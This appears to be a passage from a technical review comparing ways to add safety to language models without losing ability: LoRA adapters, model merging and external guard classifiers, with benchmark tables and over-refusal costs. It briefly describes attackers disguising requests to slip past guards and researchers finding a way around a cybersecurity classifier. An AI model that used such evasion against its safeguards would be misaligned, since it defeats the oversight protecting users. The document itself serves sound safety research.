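Two papers report much better results for adapters without a gate. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. This is the same dataset s1.1-32B lost 31 points after training on. They compared five passes of full finetuning with ten passes of rank-1 LoRA applied only to the MLP layers (the part of each transformer block that processes each position separately).

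They tested safety on the 310 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and ability on competition maths, graduate-level science and two sets of coding problems. In their plots, LoRA reaches about the same safety as full finetuning and keeps reasoning close to the original level in all three models. The 14B model got a little worse at coding and the 8B model a little worse at maths, while the 7B model sometimes improved. Higher ranks did not help. In the 14B model, which has 48 layers, changing only the middle 16 worked almost as well as changing all of them, and better than changing 16 early or late ones.

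Their explanation starts from the number of directions in which training changes the weights. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its stable rank is

(sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

A matrix with singular values of 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 6/4 = 1.5, and one with three equal singular values has a stable rank of 3. Fully finetuning the 14B model produced changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. If refusing requires a change in only one or a few directions, the changes in other directions are unnecessary and may damage reasoning.

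Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove a version of this for a linear model that knows one task and then learns another. Full finetuning fits the new task perfectly and erases the old one. LoRA uses its rank on the new task first, and any rank left over removes the strongest parts of the old solution. If Δ is the leftover rank and D is the number of dimensions over which the old ability is spread (its stable rank), the loss on the old task is at most about

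C × Δ / D

where C is roughly the loss from forgetting the old task completely. With D = 118.5 and a rank that is 2 too high, the damage is at most 1.7% of C. With D = 1.2, the formula allows the whole ability to disappear. The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular sets of inputs, which takes for granted a good part of what isolation is supposed to achieve.

The theory implies that LoRA protects complex abilities better than simple ones. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ordinary language tasks. They suggest this is because following instructions has fewer dimensions than reasoning, but this model was also much smaller than the others.

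The main comparison may overstate LoRA's advantage, because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is high for full finetuning. Refusals also account for some of the gap. For the coding tests, Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed a standard opening that makes every model start writing code, partly because the fully finetuned models would otherwise often refuse. LoRA may therefore have caused fewer refusals as well as less damage to reasoning, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't measure over-refusal.

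### Safety data alone against mixed data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found that LoRA also works on instruction-tuned models, which is hard to reconcile with the failure on Qwen2-1.5B. Their safety data paired about 4,000 harmful requests, disguised to get past a model's defences, with safe responses. They did one full finetuning run on this data alone and another with 12,000 ordinary examples added. They trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the safety data alone.

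| | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Conversation (1–10) | Knowledge, MMLU (%) | Maths, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
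| Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |

LoRA trained without any ordinary examples beat full finetuning on mixed data in both safety and maths. It worked less well on Mistral-7B, lowering the model's MMLU score from 56.81 to 53.36.

Llama's MMLU score of 9.34 after full finetuning is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so lost knowledge alone can't explain it. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that such models often refused harmless instructions. Much of LoRA's advantage on this test probably comes from causing fewer of these refusals.

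Their explanation is geometric. They take the eight input directions to which the original matrix responds most strongly and the eight to which the safety change responds most strongly. They then compute the dot product of each direction in the first set with each in the second, and keep the largest. This value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full finetuning, so they describe LoRA's safety change as nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

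This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so almost any unrelated change would produce a low value. The original matrix also responds to thousands of directions outside its top eight, and an ability could depend on those. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used other measures of overlap and found that LoRA's overlap was only slightly smaller than full finetuning's. Removing more of the overlap helped on some tests but not others.

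In a second, more convincing measurement, Mou and colleagues compared the models' hidden states on harmless and harmful instructions before and after tuning. LoRA usually changed the weights more than full finetuning did. But it moved the hidden states less on harmless instructions and more on harmful ones, as a well-isolated safety change should.

### When LoRA did worse

Sun and colleagues compared gradient projection with other methods, including LoRA, which often did worse than full finetuning. Each cell gives the score after full finetuning, then after LoRA.

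| | Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | Llama-3.1-8B, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 64.33 | 44.83 | 67.28 | 56.59 |
| Supervised tuning | 57.30 / 51.39 | 90.48 / 95.54 | 57.12 / 51.20 | 97.27 / 96.62 |
| DPO | 63.22 / 61.55 | 63.60 / 68.96 | 41.22 / 58.99 | 97.66 / 87.35 |
| Supervised tuning, then DPO | 51.94 / 29.39 | 95.53 / 100.00 | 43.25 / 16.82 | 99.87 / 99.93 |

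After both stages of training with LoRA, Qwen's instruction-following score had fallen from 64.33 to 29.39. It resisted every harmful request in StrongReject but answered none of the short factual questions correctly. It still scored 64.79 on MMLU, so it wasn't refusing everything, but refusals could explain much of the loss on questions with free-form answers.

The three papers differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

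| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | reasoning, 7B to 14B | instruction-tuned, 7B to 14B | instruction-tuned, 7B and 8B |
| LoRA rank | 1 in the main runs | 8, or 16 for the 14B model | not stated in the training details |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning rate, full finetuning | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
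| Objective | supervised | supervised or DPO | supervised, DPO, or both in turn |
| Ability tests | maths, science, code | conversation, knowledge, maths, code | facts, science, knowledge, instructions and others |

The learning rate seems the most likely cause. LoRA's rate was the same as full finetuning's in the first paper, ten times higher in the second, and a hundred times higher in the third, where LoRA looked worst. LoRA usually needs a higher rate, and Mou and colleagues found that it learned slowly at low rates, but 10⁻⁴ may have been too high for training on 10,000 refusals. This remains a guess, because none of the papers trained LoRA at several rates on the same data and reported the effect on other abilities.

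Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. After a single round of supervised tuning with LoRA, MMLU scores fell by similar amounts, 2 points in both of Sun and colleagues' models and about 1 point in Mou and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models. The large losses were in instruction following, which neither of the other papers tested with the same benchmark.

A second stage doesn't have to be harmful. Mou and colleagues split their safety data into three parts and added them in successive rounds. After the third round, Llama's attack success rate was 1.5% and its MMLU score had fallen by less than a point. All three rounds used supervised tuning at the lower learning rate, whereas the two-stage runs that did badly switched to DPO at the higher one.

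Rank probably matters less. Mou and colleagues found that it had only a slight effect, though very low ranks were somewhat worse for other abilities. But rank 1 was enough for the reasoning models. A low rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move, so even a rank-1 change can be large.

### Adapters with a protected subspace

Some methods restrict which inputs an adapter can respond to. Most of them protect safety while a model learns a task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, call theirs GuardSpace:

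1. They run 520 harmful prompts through a safe model and record the inputs x to each layer.
2. They split each weight matrix into components and rank these by how much they contribute to the layer's response to harmful prompts. The 128 that contribute least become the starting point for the task adapter, and the rest stay frozen.
3. They insert a projection matrix P, so that the adapter computes BAPx. P removes every direction that the recorded inputs use, which makes Px zero for those inputs.

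Niu and colleagues used the same kind of projection during safety training, but GuardSpace preserves the layer's outputs for harmful prompts instead of ordinary ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The share of harmful answers rose from 2.4% to 56.0% with ordinary LoRA but only to 3.6% with GuardSpace, which also gave the higher maths score (28.0% against 23.8%). Nearly all the protection came from P, since 52.0% of answers were harmful without it. The share also depended on the number of harmful prompts. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than about 220.

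*SaLoRA* (2025) adds a fixed safety module to the task adapter, and *CSULoRA* (2026) corrects a task adapter after training. *LoRI* (2025) trains a safety adapter first, then continues training it on the task, changing only a tenth of the entries in one of its matrices. The tenths chosen for two different tasks have about 1% of the matrix's entries in common, the same as two tenths chosen at random.

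For its safety adapter, the phone company would reverse GuardSpace and build P from ordinary spoken questions. The adapter would then leave the model's answers to those questions unchanged, which plain LoRA can't guarantee. Answers to questions unlike the recorded ones could still change, and harmful speech would need to differ enough from harmless speech for the adapter to detect it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this reversed version.

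### Stacking a safety adapter on a task adapter

Few experiments add a separately trained safety adapter to an existing task adapter. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, did so with Llama-2-7B-chat. Their task adapter learned from 30 examples that made the model an absolutely obedient agent, and their safety adapter learned from 10 to 30 harmful requests with refusals. They combined the two as

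(1 − λ) × task change + λ × safety change

The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 rated as harmful as possible.

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful answers (%) | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

At λ = 0.4, the MMLU score held up but the model refused too many of 50 harmless prompts that looked harmful. Gudipudi and colleagues considered 0.3 more balanced, although a third of the answers were still in the worst category.

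The formula weakens the task adapter as it strengthens the safety adapter, and the task adapter caused the harm in this experiment. Running the task adapter alone at 60% strength would show how much of the improvement came from weakening it. The experiment provides little evidence about lost ability, because the task adapter taught obedience and MMLU doesn't measure how well the model learned to obey.

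The closest evidence for speech comes from Yang and colleagues, who also used LoRA when they safety-tuned finished audio models. Some of their recipes still caused severe over-refusal. Those models handle many kinds of audio, and none had first been finetuned for one narrow task.

The phone company would probably do better to train its safety adapter with the speech and task adapters already in place, so that training accounts for their combined effect. It should then keep the safety adapter separate and measure attack success, over-refusal and answer accuracy at several values of g. These values should be close together because a model's behaviour can change suddenly between neighbouring settings, as it did in the drop from 32.9% to 2.0%.

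## Can merging models combine safety with ability?

Running a safety adapter at partial strength is a simple case of model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models into one model. Merging happens after training and takes only arithmetic on the weights. The phone company could keep its finished assistant, tune a copy for safety, and look for a mixture of the two that refuses like the copy and answers like the original.

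### Averaging weights and adding changes

The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ = α θ_safe + (1 − α) θ_able

θ_safe holds the weights of the safer model, θ_able those of the more capable one, and α is the safer model's share. Another way to see this uses task vectors. A task vector is the change that training made to a model's weights, τ = θ_trained − θ_start. If both models started from the same weights, the average is

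θ = θ_start + α τ_safe + (1 − α) τ_able

So averaging weakens both changes. If the capable model is the starting point, τ_able is zero, and averaging applies only the safety change, at strength α, which acts like g in the last section. Task arithmetic is more flexible because it lets a developer choose the strength of each change separately. It requires the starting weights, while averaging needs only the two finished models, as *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) points out.

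In a hypothetical model with two weights that start at (1, 1), task training moves them to (1.5, 0.8) and safety training moves them to (0.9, 1.8). The changes, called task vectors, are (0.5, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.8). Averaging 60% of the task model with 40% of the safe model gives (1.26, 1.20), which shrinks the task's main change from 0.5 to 0.26 and safety's from 0.8 to 0.20. Adding both task vectors to the starting weights at full strength gives (1.4, 1.6), which keeps more of each main change, but the two vectors still partly cancel.

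TIES tries to prevent this cancelling:

1. It keeps the largest entries of each task vector and sets the rest to zero. Keeping half leaves (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.8).
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the nonzero changes with that sign, which gives (0.5, 0.8) and final weights of (1.5, 1.8).

DARE works because many of the small changes made by finetuning are redundant. It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, (0.5, −0.2) might become (1.0, 0). With only two weights, this could introduce a large error, but across billions of weights the errors largely cancel. When two models are merged with p = 0.9, only about 1% of the weights receive a change from both, so the changes rarely conflict. A developer then combines the resulting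 vectors by averaging or with TIES.

TIES works well in the example because the large changes are the ones that matter. In a real model, the size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance, and the −0.2 that TIES discarded could have been essential to the task. MagMax, one of the methods compared with replay earlier, also relies on size, and it protected safety less well than the methods with a buffer.

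### A merged vision-language model

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee and colleagues merged two copies of their vision version of LLaMA-2-Chat. One had been safety-tuned on VLGuard, and its accuracy on image questions had collapsed. The other had been trained on more conversations about images. They tried a range of ratios and chose 40% of the safety-tuned copy and 60% of the other. All figures below are percentages.

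| | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model before safety tuning | 54.4 | 96.2 | 64.3 |
| Safety-tuned copy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 42.3 |
| Merged by averaging | 0.31 | 0.72 | 61.6 |
| Merged with TIES | 0.37 | 1.76 | 60.7 |
| Merged with DARE | 0.93 | 1.37 | 61.1 |

The averaged model was about as safe as the safety-tuned copy and recovered 19 of the 22 lost points of accuracy. Most of that recovery must have come from MME, the yes-or-no test on which the safety-tuned copy scored 2%. The MME score rose to about 60% if merging left the other two test scores unchanged, or to about 52% if it fully restored them. The 2% score probably reflected refusals or badly formatted answers, so merging may have done more to reduce these than to restore any ability to interpret images.

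The two copies came from the same vision model, so the merged model contains 40% of the safety change. The attack success rate still stayed below 1%, which suggests that the tuning on VLGuard had gone well past what was needed to make the model refuse. A useful control would be the vision model with only 40% of the safety change added. If it did just as well, the conversation-trained copy would be unnecessary.

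Lee and colleagues didn't report over-refusal for the merged LLaMA model, but they did when they repeated the experiment with Vicuna. Merging lowered Vicuna's over-refusal rate from 92.8% to 31.1%, not far above its level before safety tuning, while the attack success rate stayed around 1% on both text and images. Few methods in the earlier sections reduced over-refusal this much with so little loss of safety. Accuracy recovered less well. Safety tuning had lowered it from 61.1% to 39.9%, and merging raised it to 49.4%, which is less than half of what was lost.

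The 40% share was chosen using a score that averages accuracy with 100 minus the mean attack success rate. The vision model scores 44.5 before safety tuning, while a model that refused everything would score 50. The paper doesn't describe separate data for choosing the ratio, and the search seems to have used the same benchmarks as the final comparison. Reusing them can't explain a recovery of 19 points, but it makes the ranking of the merging methods unreliable. Averaging beat TIES and DARE by less than a point on the combined score, a gap that a slightly luckier ratio could explain.

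Further merging the averaged model with the vision version of Tulu-2 raised accuracy to 63.2%, with attack success rates of 1.09% on text and 0.98% on images. Tulu-2's instruction training differed from LLaMA-2-Chat's, so merged models don't need to have had the same instruction training.

### Averaging a model with its earlier self

Sun and colleagues compared gradient projection with merging and other methods. To merge, they averaged each safety-tuned model with the model it came from, but they didn't state the ratio. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.33 on following instructions and 44.83 on StrongReject, which tests resistance to disguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.28 and 56.59.

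The last two columns below show the share of the lost ability that merging recovered and the share of the safety gain that it kept. These shares are calculated from the averages of the six ability tests and the four safety tests.

| | Following instructions, tuned → merged | StrongReject, tuned → merged | Lost ability recovered | Safety gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supervised | 57.30 → 61.74 | 90.48 → 66.65 | 55% | 60% |
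| Qwen, DPO | 63.22 → 62.48 | 63.60 → 50.12 | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen, supervised then DPO | 51.94 → 60.44 | 95.53 → 73.44 | 53% | 67% |
| Llama, supervised | 57.12 → 63.96 | 97.27 → 77.34 | 73% | 42% |
| Llama, DPO | 41.22 → 63.36 | 97.66 → 73.22 | 90% | 74% |
| Llama, supervised then DPO | 43.25 → 62.11 | 99.87 → 83.29 | 82% | 59% |

Merging had its usual effect on Qwen after supervised tuning, restoring much of the lost instruction following but removing about half of the gain on StrongReject.

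A baseline for judging that trade is the case where every score changes in proportion to α. Merging would then keep a share α of the safety gain and recover a share 1 − α of the lost ability, so the two shares would always add up to 100%. Merging could do better if the ability loss is lowest at the old weights, the safety loss is lowest at the new weights, and each rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point. Going halfway would then cause only a quarter of the damage to ability and leave only a quarter of the safety problem. That means keeping 75% of the safety gain and recovering 75% of the lost ability, for a total of 150%.

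In these six runs they add up to between 97% and 164%, and exceed 100% in five. Merging helped most in the two Llama runs that included DPO, where tuning had done the most damage. For Qwen with DPO, which had lost little ability, merging worked no better than a proportional trade.

Merging also did better than adding 10,000 general examples to the training data. It needed no extra data and left the models safer in all six runs and more capable in five. Gradient projection did better still, with average safety 4 to 16 points higher than merging's and average ability within a point of it in every run. This makes sense because merging weakens the whole safety change, including the parts that do no harm, while projection removes only the part that conflicts with the reference examples. Still, the merging results cover only one ratio for each model, and a larger share of the safety-tuned model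 would have closed some of the gap in safety.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether averaging a model with an earlier version of itself reduces the alignment tax. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and its scores on reading comprehension and translation fell as its reward rose. They compared averaging with early stopping, weight penalties, LoRA and distillation over a range of settings. For a given reward, averaging preserved more ability than nearly all of the others. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks when they replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data. They suspect this is because the replayed data covered only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data.

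Lin and colleagues also averaged one part of the network at a time. Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. They attribute this to the lower layers handling basic features of language, which both versions of the model need. If the two versions have learned somewhat different features for the same purpose, combining them makes it less likely that all the useful features fail together.

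They then gave each third of the network its own ratio, which improved the results further. Splitting it into six or nine parts was slightly worse than three, probably because of overfitting. They recommend an average α of 0.2, which in their formula gives the newly trained model a weight of only 20%. That figure may not carry over to safety tuning, because their reward measured general preferences, and a model can keep most of its helpful style at a weight where it no longer refuses a disguised request.

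### Merging safety into a task-trained model

Most recent work on merging for safety starts with a model that has lost refusals through task training, and tries to repair it without losing the task. The phone company has this problem too. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge a safety adapter into a task adapter, but only in the layers that seem to need it:

1. They train a separate LoRA adapter on 100 to 2,500 safety examples and keep the version that gives the fewest harmful answers.
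2. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model. The difference, V, represents what the original developer's instruction and safety training changed.
3. They project the task adapter's change onto the directions in V and compute the cosine similarity between the change before and after projection. A low value means that the task pushed the layer away from those directions.
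4. Where the similarity is below a threshold, usually about 0.7, they replace the task change with an average of the task and safety changes. The safety adapter's share is between 10% and 40%.

The table gives results for school maths. Each cell shows the maths score, followed by the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm test that got an unsafe answer.

| | Before task training | After task training | Selective merge, averaging | Selective merge, TIES |
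|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 27.0 / 7.5 | 26.5 / 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 78.5 / 8.8 | 74.2 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 | 60.7 / 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 78.4 / 10.1 | 56.7 / 15.5 |

With averaging, the models kept almost all of what they had learned about maths, and three improved slightly. Harmful answers fell sharply, and in three models they became rarer than before task training. The safety adapter must have contributed to this, because weakening the task adapter alone could be expected at best to restore the original rate.

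DARE's results were within a point of those from averaging. TIES worked for Llama-2, but it returned the other models almost to where they had started and lost most of the maths gain. Djuhera and colleagues leave explaining this to later work. These results show that the simple two-weight example, where TIES kept everything that mattered, is a poor guide to how it performs in practice.

Another method, RESTA, trains a copy of the model on harmful data and subtracts the resulting changes throughout the model. With RESTA, Qwen2.5's maths score fell to 56.3 and 18.3% of its answers were still harmful, a much worse result than adding selected safety changes.

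The tests don't measure over-refusal, and none of the harmful requests were disguised. The plots for choosing the threshold use the same maths and DirectHarm tests as the main results, so the final figures may be slightly too favorable. MMLU, one of the checks on general ability, is not very informative for Llama-2, which scored 23.6% even before task training, below the 25% expected from guessing.

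Merging worked much less well in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026). Paramkusham trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal or financial data, then added half of a separately trained safety change. In the models with earlier safety training, the attack success rate rose by about 1 point. Gemma-2 2B also lost a further 0.04 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions scored from 0 to 1.

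The safety adapter may be the cause, because merging can't add refusals that neither model has learned. It was trained on 10,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a general preference dataset, while the SafeMERGE adapters were trained on safe responses to harmful requests.

Paramkusham also describes a mistake that is easy to make with LoRA. It is tempting to merge the two adapters' matrices separately, as B₁ + λB₂ and A₁ + λA₂. Multiplying these gives

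B₁A₁ + λB₁A₂ + λB₂A₁ + λ²B₂A₂

With λ = 0.5, the safety change B₂A₂ has a quarter of its full strength instead of half, and the two middle terms belong to neither adapter. The correct method multiplies each adapter's matrices first and then adds the products, giving B₁A₁ + λB₂A₂. A developer can store this result exactly as a single adapter whose rank is the sum of the two ranks.

### What a company with little data can do

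Merging doesn't need the task's original training data, so it is useful to a company that has deleted that data. Some versions don't need safety data either. For example, the method in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) restores safety by averaging the weights of the finetuned model with those of the aligned model it came from.

Merging could help the phone assistant only if the second stage changed the language model. If the company froze the language model and trained just the speech encoder and adapter, the language model still has its original weights, and averaging them with themselves does nothing. If the company did update the language model, it could average the original and updated versions and leave the speech parts alone. But the original text model has never received speech, so giving it a large share of the average could make the assistant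 worse at understanding callers. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) reports a similar problem with images. Merges that favored the original text model preserved its language skills but did worse on image tasks, and no ratio was clearly best.

The company would probably do better to average its stage-three assistant with the safety-tuned copy from stage four. Merging depends on a shared architecture and a recent common starting point, and these two models have both. Networks trained separately from scratch can store the same skill in different places, so averaging their weights would usually produce nonsense. *SafeGene* (2026) notes that even within one model family, repair by merging often needs matching adapter structures.

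The ratio is harder to get right with little data. The shares of the safer model that worked were 10% to 40% in SafeMERGE's selected layers and 40% in the vision experiment, but they applied to safety changes of different sizes, so neither is a reliable default. *EnchTable* (2025) sets a starting ratio without test questions by scaling the safety vector to about the same length as the task vector. In the two-weight example, the safety vector has length 0.81 and the task vector 0.54, so the method would multiply the safety change by about 0.67. It then adjusts this scaling layer by layer to reduce interference. Equal lengths don't guarantee a good balance, though, because a small change in a sensitive direction can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

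The merged models still need testing, which uses up recorded questions, the company's scarcest resource. With only 100 of them, the best-scoring of ten ratios may have come out ahead by chance. The company could try three or four ratios instead and choose between them using one set of harmful requests, borderline harmless requests and ordinary questions. It should then measure the chosen model on a second set. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), which copies a refusal direction from the original model into a finetuned one, also sets aside validation sets of harmful and harmless prompts for its weight changes.

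*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model can be safe in some areas and not in others, so the questions should also cover the assistant's different subjects. If no ratio gives acceptable results on all three measures, the company can discard the merged model and still have both originals.

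## Is an external guard better than retraining?

An external guard is a separate classifier that checks requests, answers or both, and can block an answer before the user gets it. The phone company could put one around its stage-three assistant and leave the weights unchanged, so the assistant itself wouldn't lose any abilities. Callers could still find it less useful, because the guard will sometimes block harmless questions. The guard also costs money to run and may make callers wait longer for answers.

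### Where a guard sits

An input guard checks each request before the main model answers. An output guard checks the answer, all at once or a few words at a time as the model writes it. An exchange guard checks the request and the answer together, which helps when the answer looks harmless on its own.

Most of these guards are language models trained to classify text. A linear probe is much cheaper, because it reuses hidden states that the main model has already computed. It calculates

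p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers in those hidden states, and training sets w and b. The probe doesn't change the main model, but it fits only one version of it. If the company finetunes the assistant again, it will probably have to retrain the probe too, while a separate classifier can stay as it is.

The company also has to decide what to do with requests the guard flags. If the system refuses them, a false alarm leaves a caller without an answer, but if it answers them and a person checks the calls later, a false alarm wastes only the reviewer's time.

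### What false alarms cost

Suppose callers make 10,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. A guard catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,900 |
| Stopped | 95 | 99 |
| Let through | 5 | 9,801 |

Although the guard lets 99% of harmless requests through, slightly more than half of the requests it stops are harmless. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, that share would be about 91%. The difference matters a lot to someone who reviews the stopped requests, but the chance that a harmless request is stopped is 1% in both cases.

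The company can compare the guard with retraining by counting the harmless questions each system answers correctly. If a system refuses a share r of the 9,900 harmless questions and answers the rest with accuracy a, it answers 9,900 × (1 − r) × a correctly. The table assumes that the stage-three assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and that the guard and all three retrained versions stop the same share of harmful requests.

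| | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy on the rest | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, no retraining | 0% | 90% | 8,910 |
| Guard | 1% | 90% | 8,821 |
| Retrained, some accuracy lost | 0.5% | 88% | 8,668 |
| Retrained, more refusals | 3% | 90% | 8,643 |
| Retrained with little damage | 0.2% | 89.8% | 8,872 |

An external guard with a 1% false-alarm rate is equivalent to losing 0.9 points of accuracy. Retraining can do better than this guard if done carefully, but it can also do far worse if done carelessly. Safety tuning raised over-refusal by as much as 84 points in one audio model and lowered average accuracy by 31 points in a reasoning model.

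It's easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. Many benchmarks already count a refusal as a wrong answer, so subtracting refusals separately would count them twice. Over-refusal rates on tests such as XSTest come from harmless requests that look dangerous, and ordinary callers make few of those. If 200 of the 9,900 harmless requests look dangerous and a retrained model refuses 20% of them, it refuses 40 requests, or 0.4% of all the harmless ones, assuming it doesn't also refuse ordinary questions.

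*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports real figures for a system that checks conversations after the model has replied. Anthropic has its model Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation in a few words. At a 1% false-positive rate, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. In the example above, it would flag 78 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. The true share of harmful conversations it catches could be lower, because the comparison leaves out any that the stronger classifier also missed. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. A narrowly finetuned model might be a much poorer judge of its own conversations than Fable 5.

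### What deployed guards cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input guard and an output guard that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples. A language model generated the examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow. On 5,000 real conversations, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the guards lowered the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's defences) from 86% to 4.4%.

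Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then tried to reduce the compute the guards need and make them harder to get past. Attackers had learned to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone, so the researchers switched to an exchange guard, which reads the two together. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

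| | Cost, relative to the older guards (%) | Real traffic refused (%) | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output guards | 100 | 0.073 | 18.7 |
| Exchange guard | 150 | 0.038 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5.1 |

The systems in the last two rows save money by checking most traffic with a cheap first check and passing only suspicious exchanges to an expensive classifier. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small classifier costs about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. A probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5%, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the small classifier system's cost. The first check can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check.

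For the exchanges it passes on, the final system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The safety figures in the table are based on very few failures: 13 for the older guards, and two, five and one for the other three. The test questions and the rewards for attackers also changed during testing. So the older guards were probably weaker, but the ranking of the other three is uncertain.

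Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older guards refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the version and traffic used as the baseline. The final rate is still very low. It comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking any of it, and it counts everything the system would have refused, including harmful requests. At that rate, the guard in the phone example would stop at most five harmless requests instead of 99.

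However, these guards cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. A guard with a wider scope must judge many more borderline requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its guards covered cybersecurity, most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified flags, and one session can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.05%. The trade publication SC Media reports that these guards also work in two stages, a check of internal activations and then a classifier.

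When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The phone company could similarly transcribe a flagged question and send it to the original text model, which already refuses harmful requests in writing. A caller whose harmless question was flagged would then still get a reply.

### Guards over-refuse too

Anthropic deliberately makes its guards block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity guard. A retrained classifier then blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This resembles the over-refusal that follows safety tuning, but it affects only the guard.

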